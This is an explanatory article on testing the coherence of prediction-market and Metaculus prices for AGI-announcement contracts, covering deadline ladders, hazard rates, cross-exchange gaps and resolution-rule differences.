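# Consistency checks on prediction-market prices for AI timeline events

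## What AI milestone contracts pay and what a consistency check tests

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade on the outcome of future events. A standard event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise, so most readers take a price of 12 cents to mean a 12% chance. Some contracts concern advances in artificial intelligence, and the best known of these pay if a company announces artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Individual contracts use other wordings, and some leave the term undefined.

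The accuracy of prices for contracts on AI advances (milestone contracts) is hard to judge because many contracts stay open for years and a first announcement of AGI can happen only once. An analyst can still test whether today's price makes sense by running consistency checks. These compare the price with other prices that should have a fixed relation to it, with the interest the same money would earn elsewhere, with its own past values, and with shares or bonds whose value AGI would change.

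### From purchase to settlement

Every event contract starts with one trader buying a Yes share and another buying a No share, for a combined price of exactly one dollar. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, an introduction by one of the two largest exchanges, gives the example of a Yes buyer who pays 60 cents and a No buyer who pays 40. In May 2026, on the rival exchange Polymarket, one trader paid about $6 for 56 Yes shares at 11 cents each in a contract on whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would announce AGI before 2027. Another paid about $50 for 56 No shares at 89 cents each. Both trades appear in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page of Polymarket trading records. Whichever buyer is right collects the combined total of about $56.

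That money stays locked until the contract settles, unless the trader sells the shares to someone else first. Neither trader can lose more than the purchase price. Both exchanges pay a return on locked money, though Polymarket does so only in markets it selects. Kalshi offered 3.25% a year on cash and open positions in December 2025, and Polymarket offered 4% in late November 2026. Either exchange can change its rate at any time.

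Traders post their offers in an order book. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the bid, the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. In an example from Kalshi's help pages, the bid for Yes is 71 cents and the ask is 74. Buying Yes at 71 is equivalent to selling No at 29, so the same book shows a bid of 26 and an ask of 29 for No. A person who buys both shares at once pays 74 + 29 cents, or $1.03, for a pair that is certain to pay $1. Polymarket displays a single "probability", which is the midpoint between bid and ask, or the last trade price if the spread exceeds 10 cents. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered Yes at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 for a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion when the AI company went public. The No price implies a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes, so the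 page displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, although nobody could trade at that price.

Now suppose that the two asks came to less than a dollar, with Yes at 15 cents and No at 82:

- Cost today: 15¢ + 82¢ = 97¢
- Payment at settlement, whichever side wins: $1, a profit of 3¢

This is arbitrage, a set of trades that cannot lose money and may make some. On a single order book it should never last. An offer to sell No at 82 cents is also an offer to buy Yes at 18, so the exchange would immediately match it with an offer to sell Yes at 15. Polymarket also lets holders exchange a Yes and a No share of the same contract for a dollar at any time. A gap can last when the Yes share trades on one exchange and the No share on another, because nobody can merge the two shares and the trader has to lock up 97 cents until both contracts settle.

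A contract's resolution rule specifies what counts as the event and who judges it. Kalshi judges its own contracts, using sources it names in advance. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome and post a bond, typically $750, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. After two disputes, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. A Kalshi contract on the release of an AI model settles early if the event occurs and otherwise runs to its deadline, so a correct Yes buyer may be paid sooner than a correct No buyer, who always has to wait until the end.

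### Four platforms and the money in them

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange that takes dollars. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and takes a token pegged to the dollar. Manifold uses play money and lets any user write a question. Metaculus users submit probabilities or likely dates instead of trading, and the site combines these into a community forecast and scores users afterwards.

The four platforms have different kinds of AGI questions. Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI, and Kalshi offers several deadlines for that announcement, forming a deadline ladder. One user-written series of Manifold questions concerns an AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Metaculus users forecast when an AI system will first pass a list of specific tests, which in one version includes a robotics test. Around December 2025, The Information found Kalshi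 and Polymarket at 11% to 15% for an OpenAI announcement during 2026, while Manifold's traders were evenly split on whether AGI would come before or after 2036. These figures do not conflict, since they refer to different events and dates.

Traders have put very little money into the announcement contracts. By June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, according to Struct. Their trades totaled $78,000, and the order book held about $9,100 of offers. The trading total overstates the money at stake because it counts the same dollar again each time a share changes hands. By comparison, a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026 had drawn $1.82 million, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that bets tied to the football World Cup on Kalshi and Polymarket had reached $5.7 billion. Interest in the AGI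 contract seems to have fallen, since the previous edition, with a deadline at the end of 2025, drew 1,000 traders and $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

A former technology chief of Metaculus, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), examined several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on useful subjects. Among those that lasted 90 days or more, the heavily traded ones were more accurate. Among shorter ones, he found no statistically significant relation between trading volume and accuracy. AGI contracts are long and lightly traded, so on this evidence they are probably among the less reliable.

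### When a price equals a probability

The argument for reading a price as a probability rests on traders' expected profits. Let *p* be the probability that a trader gives the event and *q* the price of a Yes share in dollars. Buying Yes brings an expected profit of *p* − *q*, and buying No at 1 − *q* brings *q* − *p*. Traders who think the price is too low buy Yes and push it up, and those who think it is too high buy No and push it down. The price stops moving when neither purchase looks profitable, at *q* = *p*.

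This argument works only under several unstated conditions. Traders must care only about expected dollars, so that a dollar is worth the same to them with or without AGI. Locking up money must cost them nothing. Fees and the spread must be negligible, and people on both sides must have enough capital to keep trading until the gap closes. They must also agree on *p*. If they disagree, the price depends on how much money the optimists and pessimists each bet, and it may match nobody's belief.

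The contract must also pay a dollar if the event happened and nothing if it didn't. Polymarket's rules allow a rare third result, in which neither answer fits and each share pays 50 cents. If traders put a 2% chance on that result, a Yes share is worth a cent even when the event is impossible. That cent hardly matters for a contract priced at 60 cents, but it is half the price of a contract at 2 cents.

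Trading costs in the AGI contract are also large. In the May 2026 records, one trader bought 15 Yes shares for $1.88 and sold them within hours for $1.61, a 14% loss. With costs like that, a trader whose estimate differs from the price by about a percentage point has no reason to trade, so a quoted 12% is better read as a range a few points wide.

### Four kinds of check

Logical checks compare contracts whose payoffs are logically related. Yes and No contracts on the same question must together be worth a dollar. An announcement by the end of 2027 is also an announcement by the end of 2029, so the contract with the later deadline cannot be worth less, leaving aside the cost of waiting for the money. A contract that pays if any company makes an announcement must be worth at least as much as one that pays only if OpenAI does. These comparisons require no view about AI and no assumption about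 how traders feel about risk, but the resolution rules must match, and two contracts with nearly the same title can have different rules.

A return check accounts for the interest traders give up while their money is locked in a contract. If a safe deposit pays 4% a year, a share that is certain to pay a dollar in one year and earns no interest until then is worth about 96 cents today. A price of 96 cents is therefore not evidence that traders see a 4% chance of the share paying nothing. The analyst needs to know what return traders could earn elsewhere and what interest the exchange pays on money held in contracts.

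A movement check examines the history of a single price. A forecaster who uses information properly cannot expect to change her probability in a predictable direction, and her starting probability limits how much total change she should expect before the answer is known. A price that keeps moving up and down without getting nearer to 0 or 1 is suspect. The check assumes that price equals probability, so a suspicious history could mean that the price is faulty or that the assumption is wrong. It could also be luck, since the check uses only one contract's history.

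The most ambitious checks are cross-asset checks, which compare prediction-market prices with the prices of assets such as shares and bonds. AGI would presumably change company profits, economic growth and interest rates, so traders who expect it soon should also be paying more for some shares and less for some bonds. But the analyst must first assume how AGI would affect those assets, so a check may fail because that assumption is wrong and not because either market is mispriced.

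### Coherence and accuracy

Prices that pass every such test are coherent, meaning that one set of beliefs could have produced them all, but they may still be badly wrong. For example, one ladder on an announcement might have prices of 5%, 10% and 15% for three successive deadlines, while another has 40%, 60% and 75% for the same deadlines. Both rise with the deadline, and if No shares are priced to match, neither ladder offers arbitrage on its own. They cannot both be good forecasts, but an analyst cannot determine which one to believe by comparing prices within either ladder.

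Measuring accuracy requires many outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. One resolved contract helps very little. Early in 2025, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement that year was priced at about 27%, and at the end its Yes shares traded at a tenth of a cent. Events given a 27% chance by a perfectly calibrated forecaster fail to happen 73 times in 100, so this result is little evidence for or against the accuracy of the earlier price.

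A failed consistency check is more informative than a passed one, because if two prices contradict each other and the rules match, at least one of them is wrong as a probability. But a contradiction may persist only because correcting it isn't worth anyone's time. With about $9,100 of offers in the whole order book, a person who found a 3-cent gap and managed to trade 1,000 pairs would make $30 before fees, and might wait months for it. A gap of that size in the AGI contract probably reflects traders' lack of interest more than a mistaken belief about AI.

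### Three senses in which nobody can trade the milestone itself

People who say that AGI "cannot be traded directly" may mean any of three things, and they affect the checks differently.

Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI claims to have achieved AGI by a given date, whether or not it has. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), the register of Kalshi's US regulator, the CFTC, lists the contract as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" The short form of the rule, which the trading app Solflare reproduces in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, so the company supplies the evidence for its own achievement. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or announce it for publicity without having built it. A competitor's AGI would not trigger a payout. Polymarket's rule accepts "a consensus of credible reporting" as well as OpenAI's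 own statements. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that rates how clearly contracts resolve, gave Polymarket's rule a C in June 2026 because it names several sources but no way to decide between them.

The effect on the price can be large. ClearMarket showed the contract at 12% that day. Suppose traders thought OpenAI had a 20% chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 40% chance of announcing it if it did, and a 5% chance of announcing it if it didn't. The contract would be worth 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12. If they instead thought the chance of building AGI was 4%, with a 60% chance of an announcement if OpenAI succeeded and 10% if it didn't, the contract would be worth 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.12. The probability most readers care about, that OpenAI builds AGI, is five times higher in the first case, but the price is the same, and logical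 checks between announcement contracts cannot distinguish the two cases.

A different complaint is that no combination of traded assets would match the contract's payoff in every outcome. Contracts on share prices don't have this problem. For example, if a contract pays a dollar when a share closes at $100 or more, a trader can buy an option to purchase the share at $99 and sell an option to purchase it at $100. This pair of options pays exactly a dollar if the share closes at $100 or above, part of a dollar if it closes between $99 and $100, and nothing if it closes at $99 or below. The pair never pays less than the contract, so if the contract costs more than the pair, anyone can sell the contract, buy the pair and keep the difference. Option prices therefore put a ceiling on the contract's price, whatever its traders believe. No such pair exists for AGI. Shares in a chip maker might rise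 on the news, but nobody knows by how much, and they also move for many other reasons. A cross-asset check on a milestone contract can therefore reveal a tension between two markets, but hardly ever an arbitrage.

The last sense applies to forecasts that carry no money. A Metaculus user who gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one for the same event has made an error in reasoning, and an analyst can point it out. But no one can profit by correcting it, and there is no return to check because no capital is locked up. Manifold traders can exploit one another's inconsistencies, but they win only play money.

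## Contracts on an announcement of AGI, compared across deadlines and exchanges

Kalshi has two sets of contracts on an announcement of AGI, one for OpenAI and one for any company, each with a range of deadlines. Polymarket has a single contract on OpenAI, with a deadline at the end of 2026. Three logical checks apply to these prices. A contract with a later deadline cannot be worth less than the same contract with an earlier one. For the same deadline, a contract on any company cannot be worth less than one on OpenAI. Contracts on the same announcement with the same deadline should cost about the same on both exchanges.

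In early April 2026, Solflare displayed Kalshi's OpenAI ladder at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page that republishes exchange prices, had these figures for the any-company ladder on 28 March:

| Deadline | Displayed price |
|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51% |
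| Before July 2028 | 48% |
| Before 2029 | 56% |
| Before 2030 | 57% |
| Before 2031 | 62% |

### When a later deadline costs less

The OpenAI ladder rises with each deadline, as it should. The any-company ladder has a mistake in it, because the contract for July 2028 costs 3 cents less than the one for April 2028 and covers three more months. A trader who could deal at the displayed prices would buy Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49, and pay 97 cents for the two shares. They would then pay:

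- $1 if the first announcement comes before April 2028 (the July Yes share wins)
- $2 if it comes between April and June 2028 (both shares win)
- $1 if no company makes an announcement before July 2028 (the April No share wins)

The trader makes at least 3 cents whatever happens, but there may be nobody willing to trade at the displayed prices. Quotes from June 2026 for a similar reversal include a bid, which makes it possible to check the trade. The contract for an announcement before 2030 was displayed at 72 cents and the one for an announcement before 2031 at 69, but the highest bid for the 2030 contract was 68. At that bid, a No share cost 32 cents, not the 28 implied by the displayed price.

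| | At displayed prices | Using the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, before 2031 | 69¢ | 69¢ |
| No, before 2030 | 28¢ | 32¢ |
| Total cost | 97¢ | $1.01 |
| Lowest possible payout | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The 3-cent profit becomes a 1-cent loss, even if someone was offering the 2031 contract at 69 cents. A reversal is profitable to trade only if the bid for the earlier deadline exceeds the ask for the later one by more than the fees.

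The June prices still look odd. A buyer of this pair pays one cent more than the guaranteed payout and gets an extra dollar if the first announcement comes during 2030. A buyer who puts the chance of that at 5% should expect to gain about 4 cents. However, the buyer may have to wait until 2031 for the money, and interest on a dollar over four and a half years could easily exceed 4 cents.

Kalshi's "Collateral Return" feature might shorten the wait, because it releases money early when a trader's positions together guarantee a payout (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026, *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*). If Kalshi applies it to the AGI ladders, a trader could get most of the dollar back soon after buying the pair, so reversals larger than the spread should be rare. The exchange may restrict sales of the shares after returning the money.

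A contract with a later deadline could also rightly be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline, because the any-company rule counts only announcements made "after market issuance". If Kalshi added a later deadline a week after a company made a disputed claim to AGI, the older contracts might still pay out on that claim, but the new one could not.

### Turning a ladder into hazard rates

A ladder also contains a forecast of when the event will happen. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Whether Is Not When*, a study of trading on Polymarket. One week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of February traded at 20 cents, one with a deadline at the end of March at 63 cents, and one with a deadline at the end of the year at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, though someone who saw only the February price might have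 concluded the opposite. The prices implied a 27% chance (20 ÷ 75) that the strike would come by the end of February if it came by the end of the year.

The same division for the OpenAI ladder gives 15 ÷ 44, or 34%. The April prices therefore imply about a one-in-three chance that OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026, given that it does so before 2030.

The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The price rises by 11 points between the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, but OpenAI can make its first announcement in 2027 only if it has not already made one, which has an 85% chance. The hazard rate for 2027 is therefore 11 ÷ 85, or 13%. For periods longer or shorter than a year, the annual rate is

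*h* = 1 − [(1 − *F*₂) ÷ (1 − *F*₁)]^(1/*t*)

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the prices for the earlier and later deadlines and *t* is the number of years between them. For the first period *F*₁ is zero, and about nine months of 2026 remained.

| Period | Chance of a first announcement | Chance of none before the period | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2026 | 15% | 100% | 20% |
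| 2027 | 11% | 85% | 13% |
| 2028–2029 | 18% | 74% | 13% |

The April prices imply a falling hazard rate, meaning that the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in a given year, if it hasn't already, is highest in 2026. Traders may have had a reason to favor that year, such as an expected product launch, but the rate can also fall because they are uncertain about OpenAI's situation. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the company is close to an announcement and has a 70% chance of making it in any given year, and an 85% chance that it is in no hurry and has an annual chance of only 10%. The three contracts would then be worth 15, 27 and 43 cents, almost exactly the April prices. The annual chance is constant in both cases, but if 2026 passes without an announcement, traders become more confident that OpenAI is in no hurry and lower their estimate for the next year.

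The 2027 contract may also have been a few cents too expensive. At 12 cents instead of 15, the hazard rate would be 16% both for the rest of 2026 and for 2027, and the early peak would disappear. Three cents is well within the expected error for a thinly traded contract. The later prices may also be too low, since buyers of long-dated contracts want compensation for locking up their money. Correcting for a discount of 4% a year would put the hazard rate for 2028–2029 nearer 18% than 13%. This is an upper limit, because Kalshi pays interest on positions and a Yes share can pay out early.

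Fan and colleagues take the price of the latest deadline as given and calculate what the earlier contracts would cost if the hazard rate never changed. For a ladder that reaches 44% at the end of 2029, this benchmark gives 11 cents for the 2027 contract and 24 cents for the 2028 contract. The actual prices were 15 and 26 cents, so the only information the ladder adds about timing is that these prices were 4 and 2 cents above the benchmark.

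Their results give little reason to trust differences of that size. They scored forecasts by the probability assigned to the actual outcome and found that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket's ladder prices concerned when an event would happen. The rest concerned whether it would happen at all. Across 208 unscheduled events, such as military strikes, only 56% of the contracts that eventually paid out were priced above 50% one day before the first report. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, prices favored the right outcome every time. An AGI announcement has no public date, so it probably resembles the strikes more than the central-bank decisions.

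The any-company ladder has an even steeper early peak. Its prices imply a hazard rate of about 30% a year until April 2028 and only 9% a year from then until 2031. The reversal produces a negative hazard rate for the second quarter of 2028, which is impossible. Fan and colleagues repair such reversals by replacing the reversed prices with their average, here 49.5 cents for both deadlines. That makes the forecast coherent, but the hazard rate still drops from 13% for just the second half of 2028 to 2% for all of 2029. Nobody is likely to believe that the chance of an announcement will fall so sharply. Small errors in neighboring prices cause large errors in hazard rates, so it is safer to calculate the rates over periods of two years or more.

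### OpenAI against any company

The prices for an announcement before 2030 were 57% for any company and 44% for OpenAI, so they pass this check. Buying Yes on any company and No on OpenAI would have cost 57 + 56 cents, or $1.13. The pair pays $2 if another company announces AGI and OpenAI does not, and $1 otherwise, so the extra 13 cents is the price of the $2 outcome.

Kalshi's OpenAI contracts have no April 2028 deadline, but assuming a constant hazard rate between the surrounding deadlines gives a probability of about 29%, compared with 51% for any company. The gap is therefore 22 points in April 2028 and 13 points at the end of 2029. This gap is the probability that another company has announced AGI and OpenAI hasn't. It can shrink only if OpenAI announces AGI after a rival does, so the prices imply at least a 9% chance of that happening by the end of 2029.

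Those beliefs are coherent, since a rival's announcement would put pressure on OpenAI to follow, and it would have almost two years to do so. But the two sets of prices are several days apart, and the any-company ladder has a reversal at this point, so the pattern could easily be noise.

Whether the "any company" contract must be worth at least as much as the "OpenAI" contract also depends on the rules. The any-company rule requires that a company "officially announces" AGI. The OpenAI ladder requires only an announcement, described in the CFTC register as a "claim". If Kalshi decided that an informal remark by an OpenAI executive was a claim but not an official announcement, the OpenAI contract would pay and the any-company contract would not.

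新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told investors on an earnings call in late August 2026 that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks. Nvidia is a company and an earnings call is an official occasion, so the remark could count as an announcement. But "for many tasks" is a large qualification for a technology called general, and the rule text on PredictMarketCap has no definition of AGI that would settle the matter. If remarks like this count, an any-company contract should be worth nearly a dollar. Buyers at 50 or 60 cents were betting partly on AI companies and partly on how strictly Kalshi would interpret its rule.

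### The same announcement on two exchanges

In mid-June 2026, one price aggregator showed an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2027 at 5% on Kalshi and 13% on Polymarket. The Polymarket figure is believable, since ClearMarket listed it at 12% earlier that month. The Kalshi figure is more doubtful because it is 10 points below the April price, and in a thin market it could come from an old trade.

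Yes on Kalshi costs 5 cents and No on Polymarket costs 87, so the pair costs 92 cents and pays $1 if both exchanges reach the same decision. Taken at face value, that is a profit of 8.7% in six and a half months, or about 16% a year.

In practice, the trader would probably get worse prices. These might be 7 cents on Kalshi and 89 cents on Polymarket, where one buyer of No paid that price in May. Polymarket's fees seem low, as Struct recorded only $71 in fees on the first $78,000 of trading in this contract. If fees on the two exchanges total one cent, the pair costs 97 cents and returns 3.1%, or 5.7% a year. The same money deposited at 4% would have earned about 2 cents, so the trader makes about one cent more per pair.

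The remaining risk is that the exchanges disagree:

| Kalshi's decision | Polymarket's decision | Payout of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 |
| No | No | $1 |
| Yes | No | $2 |
| No | Yes | $0 |

A 1% chance of the last outcome is enough to eliminate the one-cent advantage. That outcome is also the more likely kind of disagreement, because Polymarket has the broader rule. It accepts either credible reporting or a statement by any "official representative" of OpenAI. A vague statement that newspapers treat as an announcement could trigger a payout on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

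OpenAI made roughly that kind of statement on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

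Press reports interpreted Brockman's remarks differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated them as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) mentioned only the beginning of an "AGI era". Siegler summarized Brockman's answer as "yes-ish".

Under Kalshi's rule the case for Yes looks weak, since Brockman avoided making a formal declaration when he had the chance. Polymarket's rule is harder to apply. OpenAI's president is certainly an official representative, but saying that we live in the AGI era is not quite the same as saying that OpenAI has created an AGI, and reports disagreed about what he meant. A strict reader would probably say No on both exchanges. It is unclear how either exchange treated the statement, and a trader holding the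 pair from June would have had reason to worry.

OpenAI's incentives make such statements likely. The company once had to be careful with the word "AGI", because declaring it had consequences under an agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner. That agreement has ended, as Miller reported on 27 April in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026). Siegler argues that AGI is now a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. 新智元 adds that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and needs an achievement to show investors before then, because a more valuable and profitable rival will already be listed. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives the end of 2026 as his date for AGI.

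A company about to sell shares also has a reason to be careful, since investors might sue over a factual claim that turned out to be false. Talk of an "AGI era" gets most of the publicity with less legal risk. If OpenAI sees it this way, it is more likely to make a vague statement than a clear one, and the two exchanges are most likely to disagree about vague statements. The April prices for the OpenAI ladder date from before the Microsoft agreement ended, so they may be a poor guide to the chance of an announcement now.

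Large sums have already depended on this kind of disagreement. Traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, where she appeared on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics. Trading had reached $47.3 million in Kalshi's market on the show's performers and over $10 million in a similar Polymarket contract, according to the law firm Steptoe. The two exchanges settled the question differently. Cohen (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, found unhappy traders on both, and at least one of them complained to the CFTC about Kalshi. Such traders have few ways to appeal, and Kalshi has no formal system for resolving disputes, as a commentary on interest.co.nz points out.

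Prices on the two exchanges can differ without either being wrong. If traders agree on the probabilities and ignore costs, the gap equals the chance that only Polymarket pays minus the chance that only Kalshi pays. The 8-point gap in June would be correct if traders saw an 8% chance of a statement that satisfied Polymarket's rule but not Kalshi's. That chance might have seemed high before September, but it looks possible after Brockman's briefing. Even so, most of the gap probably came from old quotes and wide spreads.

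### How often prices fail these checks

Reversals in a ladder are rare on busy markets. Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 ladders, and 282 of these had enough recent trades to test. This gave 12,573 observations, one per ladder for each day it could be tested. In only 0.6% of them was a contract with a later deadline more than 2 cents cheaper than one with an earlier deadline.

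Kalshi's any-company ladder had a 3-cent reversal in March, and the June quotes had another. These two examples were noticed because they were odd, so they cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that AGI ladders are less orderly than ladders on wars. Two likely reasons are that less money is traded on AGI ladders and that traders who correct an error in them wait longer to be paid than they would for a contract on next month's events. The 0.6% comes from the prices of past trades, some of them up to three days old, so some of the few reversals it counts may not have been tradable.

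Prices for the same event on different exchanges disagree much more often. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) covers 102,275 events from ten exchanges between 2018 and August 2025. Language models found contracts with the same or overlapping conditions, and a person checked samples of the results. About 6% of the events had a match on another exchange. Among the 1,000 most heavily traded combinations, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from where they should have been after trading costs. More trading reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

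Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always bought the matched pair with the highest annual return and held it until settlement. Over 800 days and 15 trades, this trader would have earned about 1,219%. That figure is a poor guide to how much money anyone could have made, because the simulation used typical spreads instead of the offers available at the time. Picking the highest return at every step also favors pairs with errors in the data or hidden differences in the rules.

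Such differences are easy to miss. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the software and the human checker wrongly classified the contracts as equivalent.

The 2024 US presidential election is the best comparison for AGI, because the exchanges had different rules for what most people saw as one event. Polymarket paid if the main news networks declared Donald Trump the winner, and Kalshi paid if he was inaugurated. Trading volume reached $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi, yet before election night the prices differed by about 3 cents on average and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. Gebele and Matthes treat a Trump inauguration as implying that the networks had declared him the winner, and conclude that the gap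 offered a guaranteed profit. They concede in a footnote that a candidate the networks declared the loser could still take office, in which case both sides of their trade would lose. That risk was tiny for the election, but the chance that the two exchanges disagree about an AGI announcement could be several percent.

Estimates of arbitrage within a single exchange depend heavily on how researchers define it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Polymarket traders made $10.6 million by combining Yes and No shares on the same question, and another $29 million from sets of contracts in which exactly one must pay out, such as one for each candidate in an election. Gebele and colleagues applied stricter definitions to the same twelve months, April 2024 to April 2025, and found $291,424.

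Gebele and colleagues left out the first kind of trade because they reasoned that Yes and No are two views of one order book. To confirm this, they rebuilt the books from 308 million messages over a week in May 2026 and found that the two sides mirrored each other except in 20 isolated cases, which looked like data errors. For sets of contracts, the earlier estimate had carried old prices forward for up to 5,000 blockchain blocks, nearly three hours, and had allowed traders to leave out unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought No shares and converted them into cash and other shares within about ten seconds. Their figure surely misses some profitable trades, but it is a better guide than the earlier estimate to how much money was available without risk.

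Gebele and colleagues' most useful result for the AGI contracts concerns how long traders must wait for their money. When exactly one contract in a set must pay, the Yes shares together should cost a dollar. If they cost less, a trader can buy them all but has to hold them until settlement. If the No shares are too cheap, Polymarket lets the trader convert them at once. In order books sampled over five weeks in April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes in which the Yes shares were too cheap and only 36 in which the No shares were. One would expect this difference if traders correct errors mainly when they can get their money back quickly, but they did not test this explanation by changing a market's rules.

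Traders with software do most of this correcting. Gebele and colleagues estimated total profits of $1.12 million over the whole period studied, and all but about $32,000 of that came from conversions. Ten accounts made roughly three quarters of the conversion profits. By early 2026 the typical conversion earned only about 8 cents, so traders have to make conversions very often for the profits to add up. Polymarket's AGI contract gives them few opportunities to do that, with only 3,371 transactions in total by June 2026.

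## Metaculus forecasts of two AGI dates and the gap between them

Nobody can profit by correcting an inconsistency on Metaculus, so contradictory forecasts can persist there for years. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what looks like a large inconsistency. At the time, the median forecast was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first general AI, a gap of about 57 months. Yet on a third question, the median forecast for the time between a weakly general AI and a superintelligent one was only 25.8 months.

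### What the three questions measure

The two date questions each require one AI system to pass four tests:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) at the level of a past competition, the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
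| Mathematics or programming | Better than 75% of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Other | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari with a robot body, from written instructions |

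The forecast date for weakly general AI also depends partly on when someone runs the tests. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. But he credited a different model with each pass, and the rules require a single system to pass all four. AI companies have little reason to train a leading model on an old video game under these conditions.

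The gap question is casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). According to the LessWrong post, it appears to use the same definition of strong AI as the general-AI question, but its definition of weak AGI is unclear. The title suggests a much harder endpoint, superintelligence. Metaculus has defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, or can learn to within seven days, including professional sport and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AI could pass exams and build a model car long before it met that definition.

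If the gap question uses this definition, the forecasts are even harder to reconcile. A superintelligent AI could pass every test for general AI, so the wait for superintelligence should be at least as long as the wait for general AI, and probably much longer. Yet the median answer to the gap question was less than half the time between the two dates.

None of the three questions had resolved when Metaculus published its latest available figures, in the second half of 2026. The table compares these latest figures with those in the LessWrong post and those displayed in October 2025 beside Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the older of the two date questions.

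| | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Months between the medians | Median answer to the gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

### Why medians do not subtract

A perfectly consistent forecaster can produce numbers like those in the LessWrong post. Suppose she considers three scenarios equally likely:

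| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics holds up general AI | 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| Both arrive early | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| Both arrive late | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| **Median** | 2026 | 2031 | 2 years |
| **Mean** | 2027⅔ | 2031 | 3⅓ years |

Her median dates are five years apart, but her median gap is two years. The 2026 median comes from the scenario in which both arrive early, and the 2031 median comes from the one in which robotics causes a delay. She doesn't expect both weakly general AI in 2026 and general AI in 2031, so subtracting one date from the other doesn't give a gap she expects. The mean gap always equals the difference between the mean dates, here 3⅓ years, because means include every scenario.

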